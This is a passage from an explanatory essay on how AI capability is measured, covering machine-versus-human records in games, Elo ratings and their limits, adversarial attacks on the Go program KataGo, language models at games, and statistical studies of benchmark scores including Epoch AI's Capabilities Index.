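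Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Only the last part was quick, though people often remember machines mastering Go much faster than chess. Around 2012, the program Zen was a strong amateur that could beat a top professional if it started with four extra stones on the board. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) then thought that superhuman play was "within reach" but that Deep Blue's achievement was still greater in absolute terms. Two months after that article, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Vazquez Nunez writes that Go players around the world stayed up to watch the match. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

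Some of the jump came from hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists a November 2014 event where the programs ran on two-core laptops. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its match eleven months later. A chart of playing strength by date therefore combines the effects of better methods and more powerful hardware.

A clear result doesn't seem to guarantee fast progress. Chess, Go and checkers had one from the start, but machines still took decades to pass the best players. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classification took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. ImageNet also has a clear score, so the score can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that researchers began to use ImageNet when fast chips and large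 neural networks were becoming available, while chess researchers had to wait for better hardware.

All of these tasks have clear scores, so the record also can't show how long machines would have taken at similar tasks without them. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* suggests another reason why machines passed people at chess. The game rewards exploring thousands of separate lines of play, which computers do well and brains do badly. If that is the main reason, machines might pass people early in some work that is hard to score and much later in some work that is easy to score.

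### Victories with conditions

Even in games, a claim that a machine is superhuman can depend on details of the contest. Chinook became the world checkers champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats this as evidence only that Chinook was close to the best player. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers, unlike chess and Go so far, therefore has a standard that doesn't depend on who else is playing.

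StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time, and physical speed matters. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 in December 2018. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) rates this performance as high professional rather than superhuman, and notes that the comparison is less favourable to AlphaStar if it is held to human speed in issuing commands. AlphaStar could also view the whole map at once, while human players must move a camera around it. MaNa won a later game against a version that had to use the camera. In 2019, a new version that used the camera and had limits on its speed ranked above 99.8% of players on the public server, but this was still well short of beating everyone.

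OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Each character changes which strategies work, so a team that had spent years learning all of them could use only a small part of its knowledge. The program then won more than 99% of its games against the public under the same restriction, so it was very strong at this smaller game, but nobody knows how well it would have played the full one.

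Poker winnings can be counted exactly, but luck makes them a noisy measure of skill. A good player can easily lose money over a few hundred hands, so in 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of a two-player form of the game against four leading professionals.

### Teams of people and chess programs

After his defeat, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer during the game. He and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in 1998. People later called a human and computer playing together a centaur. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Kasparov credited their skill at managing the programs, including knowing which one to consult and when.

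A common estimate is that human partners stopped adding anything useful to a chess program's play around 2013, about seven years after programs passed the best human rating. The date is uncertain, since few strong teams of people and programs played long matches against top programs with equal hardware. Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that a good team could beat the strongest program playing alone, but by then this was probably wrong.

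For several years, chess programs could beat any person and still play better with a person's help. Rating people and programs on one scale would not have revealed this. A human partner helps only if they can spot the program's mistakes, which a much weaker player may be able to do. In other kinds of work, a system that scores above the expert baseline may also do better with an expert's help, although the chess record suggests that this can be temporary.

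### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo ratings rank all players in a single order. This works if a player who usually beats B also usually beats everyone B usually beats. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined three Go programs that break this pattern: a version of AlphaGo with only the network that suggests moves (the policy version), a version with only the network that estimates who is winning (the value version), and Zen.

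| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. No other set of single ratings could get all three right, because the programs form a loop. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore gave each program a rating r and two more numbers, x and y. The predicted chance that program 1 beats program 2 becomes

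σ(r₁ − r₂ + x₁y₂ − y₁x₂)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index. We can think of x and y as a program's position on a map. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices have the same rating, and their positions form a triangle around the centre of the map. Each then gets a bonus against its neighbour on one side and a penalty against its neighbour on the other.

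Ratings in a game with loops also depend on who is playing. If we add nine more players who always choose scissors, rock rises to the top of the table without playing any better. A developer could raise a program's rating in the same way by filling the tournament with copies of an opponent it beats.

Elo also makes the stronger assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a consistent order but don't follow this rule. One number may therefore rank the players correctly but give the wrong chance of winning.

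Grace's date for superhuman Go relies on the rule. In October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If the older version could beat Ke in at least 11% of games, then by Elo's formula the new one would beat him at least half the time. The older version had won all three of its games against Ke, so the conclusion is very likely right, but the 11% figure depends on an assumption that may not hold.

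*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses the order of its moves on one half of the board to send the other a number that identifies it. Both then look up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and play accordingly. No sensible player does this, so the existence of enormous loops doesn't mean that they will occur in tournaments.

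Czarnecki and colleagues think loops are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards the top and bottom, which gives the game the shape of a spinning top. Beginners who are trying to win can have many styles with different weaknesses, but there are few ways to play extremely well. To test this, they generated about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looks ahead, and found the expected shape. For Go, they had to use a 3-by-3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) grouped players by rating and found the same shape in chess.

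If the spinning top picture is right, a single rating should work best for the strongest players. Combining several games again requires deciding how much each one should count. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed setting the weights through an imagined contest in which one player chooses a program and the other chooses a game to expose its weaknesses. Each game's weight depends on how often the second player would choose it, so adding copies of an easy game makes no difference. With these weights, humans tied with the best programs on a set of Atari video games, although researchers had been reporting that programs scored better than humans on average.

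### Beating superhuman Go programs with bad Go

KataGo is a freely available Go program that is much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo.

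The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the whole group. More search helps, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

People can use the trick without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional almost always win. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way, so the cause is probably not a simple bug in KataGo.

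KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. This soon stopped the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two defences of their own. The table gives the win rates of attackers that had trained against each defence:

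| KataGo version | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Practice from positions typical of the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of this practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Practice that included positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Experimental version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

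Tseng and colleagues had hoped that repeated rounds would exhaust the possible attacks. The final version beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker with less than 5% as much training won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps. They also built a program with a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness, so self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays against itself may never encounter a strategy that exposes its mistake about rings, although a novice can learn the defence in minutes.

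The defences did make attacks harder, and with enough practice positions they might eventually make attacks impractical. Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, though Wang and colleagues expected the opposite because the game is adversarial and KataGo had such a large lead over people.

The attacks make the spinning top a less reliable guide to the strongest programs. Czarnecki and colleagues drew their players from ordinary search programs, which were unlikely to include one that specialised in exploiting a single opponent. Their theory also allows exceptions, because it ranks groups of strategies and doesn't require every strong player to beat every weak one. But these exceptions matter to KataGo's users because anyone can learn them.

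KataGo's Elo rating still predicts its results in ordinary games well. If one opponent in a hundred used the attack and always won, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by no more than one percentage point. Even a high average against typical opponents is very weak evidence of how a system will do against the most dangerous one. This hardly matters for a Go program, but it would matter a great deal for a system that reviews contracts, because the other side has a reason to look for wording that the system misreads.

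### Language models at games

Chess engines and AlphaZero's successors only play games. General language models, which also write code and answer legal questions, started at a much lower level. The Spectator's *LLM chess* describes how ChatGPT made elementary blunders and illegal moves against Stockfish in 2022. In 2024, Saplin tested models against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and most of them struggled to beat it. Some made illegal moves, while others shuffled their pieces until the 200-move limit. By 2025 the better reasoning models could play properly, and Saplin's leaderboard, *LLM Chess*, added a real chess engine as an opponent.

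chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates how models would rate on Lichess, a popular chess site. GPT-6 Astra has a rating of 1,996 from 61 games, which is the level of a good club player. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has 1,867 from only 11 games, with a plausible range of 1,637 to 2,098. Gemini 3 Pro, released a year earlier, has 1,963. These models differ greatly in age and general ability, but their chess ratings are too close and too uncertain to show which one plays better.

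The best chess engine already had a rating of 3,558 in 2020. The gap of about 1,560 points between Astra and a top engine is approximate because their ratings come from different lists. Taken literally, it means Astra would score about one point in 8,000 games against the engine. A language model with access to a computer could run Stockfish and play its moves, so its chess strength depends on whether the test allows tools.

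Progress has been much faster at Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of battles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from Epoch AI's test, in which models have to operate the game through the screen without help. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, where Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 20% and Astra came second with 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Someone who saw only the results at the basic difficulty might wrongly conclude that AI had mastered the game.

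Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and models have been trained on a lot of writing about it, so Epoch's researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty, compared with about 95% for top human players. This suggests that the models aren't relying only on what they learned from writing about the original. Astra's win rate was higher than in the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the increase doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better.

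Epoch AI also uses an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether models can learn an unfamiliar task through practice, as a new employee would. A person may need dozens of playthroughs to master it. AlphaZero improved by playing the same game millions of times, but in Epoch AI's early experiments, the models' scores stayed roughly flat however often they played, and well below an expert's. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI began to see average scores above the human median, and occasionally scores that match top players.

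## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

A single score can summarise language models well only if the models that do best at mathematics usually do best at coding and law as well. Elo ratings work in chess for a similar reason, because a player who beats one opponent usually beats similar opponents too. Researchers have looked for this pattern across benchmarks in samples of between 19 and 4,395 models. Scores nearly always rise and fall together, but researchers disagree about whether one factor or several explain this, and their answers depend on which models and tests they choose.

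### How to find a common factor

Most of these studies use principal component analysis or a close relative, factor analysis. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In this imaginary example, the last two columns show the results of the analysis:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 55 | 55 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
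| Q | 40 | 45 | 65 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| R | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 60 | 65 | 85 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| T | 80 | 75 | 75 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The mathematics scores are more spread out than the others, so we first standardise all three columns by subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation. Mathematics has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so T's 80 becomes 1.5. T's scores in coding and law become 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between mathematics and each of the other two is 0.8, and the correlation between coding and law is 0.6.

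Next, we look for the weighted sum of the three columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is called the first component. Its weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the others, so T's score on it is 0.61 × 1.5 + 0.56 × 1.5 + 0.56 × 0.5, or about 2.0. The three columns have a total variance of 3 and the first component has a variance of 2.47, so it accounts for 82% of the total.

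The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In this table it is the difference between coding and law, and it accounts for 13% of the variance. Someone who knew only the first component could guess most of the table fairly well, but would wrongly expect T to beat S at law.

If every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance in standardised scores. With a correlation of 0.5, this share is 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for forty, so the same correlations look stronger in a study with fewer benchmarks.

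Factor analysis treats each score as partly due to common factors and partly specific to the benchmark, including its noise. A benchmark's "loading" is its correlation with a factor. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 on a single factor and a law test has one of 0.8, the correlation between the tests should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A much higher correlation suggests that they share something besides that factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often generate tables of random scores the same size as the real table and discard any factor no larger than those found in the random tables.

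### Three factors, two or one

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence because they found little evidence that it reflected an ability to solve unfamiliar problems (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

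Later studies used very different samples. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores from Artificial Analysis on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores from developers' reports and independent tests, and had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks. Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used thousands of open models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

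| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance |

In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. A sample that runs from weak early AI models to the best recent ones is far more varied than a sample of adults, so a larger share for AI models would not show that AI ability is more unified than human ability.

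In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham found a somewhat weaker pattern in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the total weight range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of that benchmark. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from five similar models. This method is common, but it may strengthen whatever pattern the known scores already have.

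The second component was only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". A developer's priorities can therefore appear as a separate dimension, even when most scores improve together.

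Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If abilities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order, and 0.68 means about 75%, so sharing a category makes little difference.

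### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table, but developers rarely test a 2026 model on a 2020 benchmark. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the capability of the models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the full formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As before, C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.

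For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the programming benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 72% on ARC-AGI (where α(C − D) is about 0.97) and 59% on WeirdML (where it is about 0.37). Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so WeirdML can separate models over a much wider range.

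Models that took several benchmarks can be used to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and only one model has taken both. It scores 88% on the old test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below. The new test is therefore 30 points harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old test and a recent model scored 73% on the new one, the recent model is 40 points ahead, even though they took different tests.

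These links are weak when the shared models score close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 1% to 2% corresponds to 7 points on the scale, while a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to only 0.4. Ho and colleagues suspected that this had led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models did well.

According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect Anthropic's internal data with the public data, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

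#### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues tested the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The researchers measured how well one number per AI model predicted scores on each benchmark by calculating R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a good fit for such a simple statistical model, but the predictions were tested on the same scores used to fit it. Accurate predictions of scores left out of the fitting would be stronger evidence.

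The errors also follow a pattern by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Noise alone would not produce this pattern. Ho and colleagues treat it as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different abilities, which fits Burnham's second component.

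Their results also show that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the original scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that gap was equivalent to only four or five months of progress.

#### The latest values

The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of chess ratings. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It warns that a score means nothing on its own and that a specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field.

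Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, ahead of the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. A week later it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

By the formula, an increase in ECI from 169 to 174 raises the expected score on WeirdML from 87% to 91%, but on ARC-AGI only from 99.3% to 99.8%. In the middle of ARC-AGI's range, the same 5-point increase would raise the expected score by about 25 percentage points. One ECI value can also correspond to very different scores on different tests. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI listed GPT-5 mini at medium effort at about 142. The model scored 78% on practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

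#### The Bayesian version and perfect scores

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez published a new way of fitting the index, mainly to get better estimates of its uncertainty. The old method estimated the single best-fitting set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The new, Bayesian method starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more probability to combinations that fit the scores well. A model's ECI is now the mean of its probability distribution, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions are right. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed.

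The new method also expects less noise near the ends of the scale. If m is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation of actual scores is

2s√(m(1 − m))

When s is 0.1, this is 10 percentage points for an expected score of 50%, 6 points for 90% and 2 points for 99%. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting.

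Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on which number just below 100% is used to record a perfect score. For a single perfect score on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, the best-fitting expected score is about 98.8% if the score is recorded as 99.9%, and about 99.3% if it is recorded as 99.99%. That difference raises the model's estimated capability by about 2 points with ARC-AGI's slope and by 6 points with WeirdML's, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2.

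The old method was much less sensitive to this choice, because when the actual score is 100%, the squared error is only slightly larger for an expected score of 98.8% than for one of 99.3%. In the real index, a model's other scores limit the effect. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, but it then also uses the model's near-perfect scores.

The problem is likely to grow as models improve. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. A perfect score shows that a model's capability is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but not how far above, so any exact estimate of capability depends partly on the assumptions of the statistical fit.

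### Old and new models in one sample

Mixing old and new models can by itself produce a strong correlation between benchmark scores. Suppose that of two models from 2022, one scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in law, and the other scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in law. Of two models from 2026, one scores 80 in mathematics and 90 in law, and the other scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in law. In each year, the model that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in law, but the correlation between the two subjects across all four models is 0.95. Epoch AI warns that its rank correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years.

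Krakauer tested how much release date contributes to the correlations in his sample of 19 models. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only the difference between each model's score and the line, so a model counts as strong if it scores well for its release date. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After this adjustment, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive.

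This is fairly good evidence that the common factor doesn't only reflect a model's age. It doesn't show that the best current models are easy to rank, because models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and cost. In Kearns's sample, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values set through training). Large models tend to be better at most tasks, but among models of similar size, those that do well on one task also tend to do well on others.

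Krakauer also asked whether the common factor is weakening. He divided models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
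| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor peaked when developers were building larger models in similar ways, then weakened as they began to specialise and to train models for long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but the last row is very weak evidence for it. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even if their scores were unrelated, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

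Correlations also fall when models' scores become more alike. A correlation of 0.9 across all models drops to about 0.72 within a group whose scores on one of the tests are half as spread out. By late 2024 the best models were close to the top of most of these four benchmarks, so small errors made up more of the remaining differences. Among all 22 models with complete scores on the four, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance. Either real specialisation or saturated benchmarks could produce the decline in the table, and telling them apart would require larger samples on harder tests.

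Krakauer also looked at what remains of the scores after subtracting the first component. On the five-benchmark set, the average correlation between the remainders was −0.24, and he interprets the negative values as specialisation hidden beneath the common factor. Most of the negative correlation, however, follows arithmetically from the subtraction. The first component is almost a plain average of the five tests, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For five tests with similar variance, this makes the average correlation about −0.25.

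The pairs that stay positive despite this are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a remaining correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had 0.53. These pairs may reflect a difference between difficult reasoning and more routine step-by-step work. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with only seven or eight models in each period, so we shouldn't treat either group as a stable ability.

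### The choice of tests and models

Factor analysis can find a factor only if some of the tests depend on it. If a set of benchmarks has ten tests of reasoning in text and none of vision, the analysis can't show that models differ in how well they interpret images. Epoch AI tries to collect benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. But its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings, including WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that models have built.

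Haznitrama and colleagues give an example of what a standard set of benchmarks can miss. Their ten benchmarks all had loadings above 0.76 on the common factor. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, but the score on the image version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09.

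With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so we can't conclude that visual reasoning is unrelated to general capability. But scores on the ten standard benchmarks gave no sign that a visual reasoning test might behave differently, and a user who needed a model to read diagrams could easily have relied too much on those benchmarks.

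Benchmark labels can be misleading. The ADeLe Team, who are developing a rival method, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to test with the abilities their questions seem to require. They rated the validity of nine of the 14 at 0%, including sets of questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the American exams for entry to college and law school. If a "law" test and a "mathematics" test both mostly require careful reading and logic, a strong correlation between their scores is to be expected.

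#### One factor or three from the same scores

The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the choice of tests. Kearns first assumed that a task's score rises in a straight line with ability, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In another analysis of the same AI models and tasks, he assumed an S-shaped relationship and allowed for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance.

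Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the first analysis was largely a stand-in for model size, and that including size makes the separate abilities visible. But the 41–37–14 split came from a version of his analysis that left size out, and adding size changed it only to 41–36–14. The S-shaped curve therefore seems to have split the large factor. The method also allows factors to correlate, so a more general factor could still lie behind all three.

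The ECI also assumes an S-shaped curve, but gives each model only one capability. Kearns's result suggests that even when one capability fits the scores well, several may describe them better. His sample is limited to open models, taken from a leaderboard with thousands of entries but only 64 distinct architectures, or basic designs. Many of the models are therefore closely related and don't provide independent evidence.

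He also ran the stronger kind of test, predicting results that the analysis hadn't used. He left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lower 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how it relates to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale, was 1.16 with his several factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. Scores on other tasks clearly contain a lot of information about a new one, but this test doesn't show whether his factors capture it better than principal components do.

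#### A changing population

The ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis suits people better than AI because it needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. It detects only abilities that vary within the sample. If every model can read English fluently, no reading factor appears, and the same is true of any ability that every model lacks. A new generation of models can therefore change the number of factors even if the tests stay the same.

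They blame such changes for the conflicting findings of three factors, two factors and one factor, and they make a similar objection to the ECI. Its values depend on the other models and benchmarks in the data, so changing those can change the values. Epoch AI accepts that a model's value may shift slightly after an update even if nobody has retested it. This is a nuisance for anyone quoting last year's value, but it matters much less for comparing two models within one version of the index.

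The team also think it is inconsistent to call models' abilities jagged while saying that models have only one to three underlying abilities. This objection is weaker, because factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how their abilities compare with people's. If all models were very good at algebra and poor at reading clocks, and newer ones were a little better at both, one factor would describe their differences perfectly even though every model was jagged.

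ADeLe instead chooses 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different subjects. Written guidelines define how much of each ability a question demands. The team can estimate a model's chance of answering a new question correctly by comparing the question's demands with the model's results at each level of demand.

The method predicts a model's chance of answering each question correctly. Its accuracy is how often it gives a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 50%. For OpenAI's o1, the method scored 85% on new questions from tasks it had already seen and 81% on new tasks. For GPT-4o, it scored 88% and 85%.

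These predictions are for individual questions, and an index of whole benchmarks can't make them. But the 15 models tested are all from early 2025 or before, and the list of 18 abilities is also a choice. The team report that the initial choice of categories matters less than testing whether the categories predict results, and a single score should be tested the same way.

### What the average hides

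Epoch AI publishes separate ECI values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software engineering values keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from benchmarks in that field alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general value of 160. On a mathematics test of difficulty 155, those 5 points would raise its expected score from 50% to 74% if the test's slope is 0.21, or to 60% if it is 0.08.

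GPT-6 Astra's scores show why an adjustment for difficulty is necessary. The model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and, in Artificial Analysis's tests, 59% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. The software test may be harder, so the gap doesn't establish that Astra is much better at mathematics than at software. Separate values for the two fields can correct for this as long as the benchmarks are still informative, but fewer mathematics benchmarks remain informative as a model improves in that field. Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field, and Astra's 98% doesn't count towards that minimum.

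These separate values can't show which field is progressing faster. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in each field, so the gap between them would be 20 points in both mathematics and software even if the real improvement in mathematics had been twice as large. The values can still show that one company's models are unusually strong in a field, or that a new model has made a sudden jump in it.

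A newer model can also be worse at something that matters to its users. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated business projects. Astra's analysis was better, but GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models on presentation. Someone who prepares slides for clients might reasonably keep using the older model.

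AA-Omniscience, another test from Artificial Analysis, measures a model's accuracy on factual questions and its "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate is the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly.

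The firm's later tests show that leading models still differ enormously:

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

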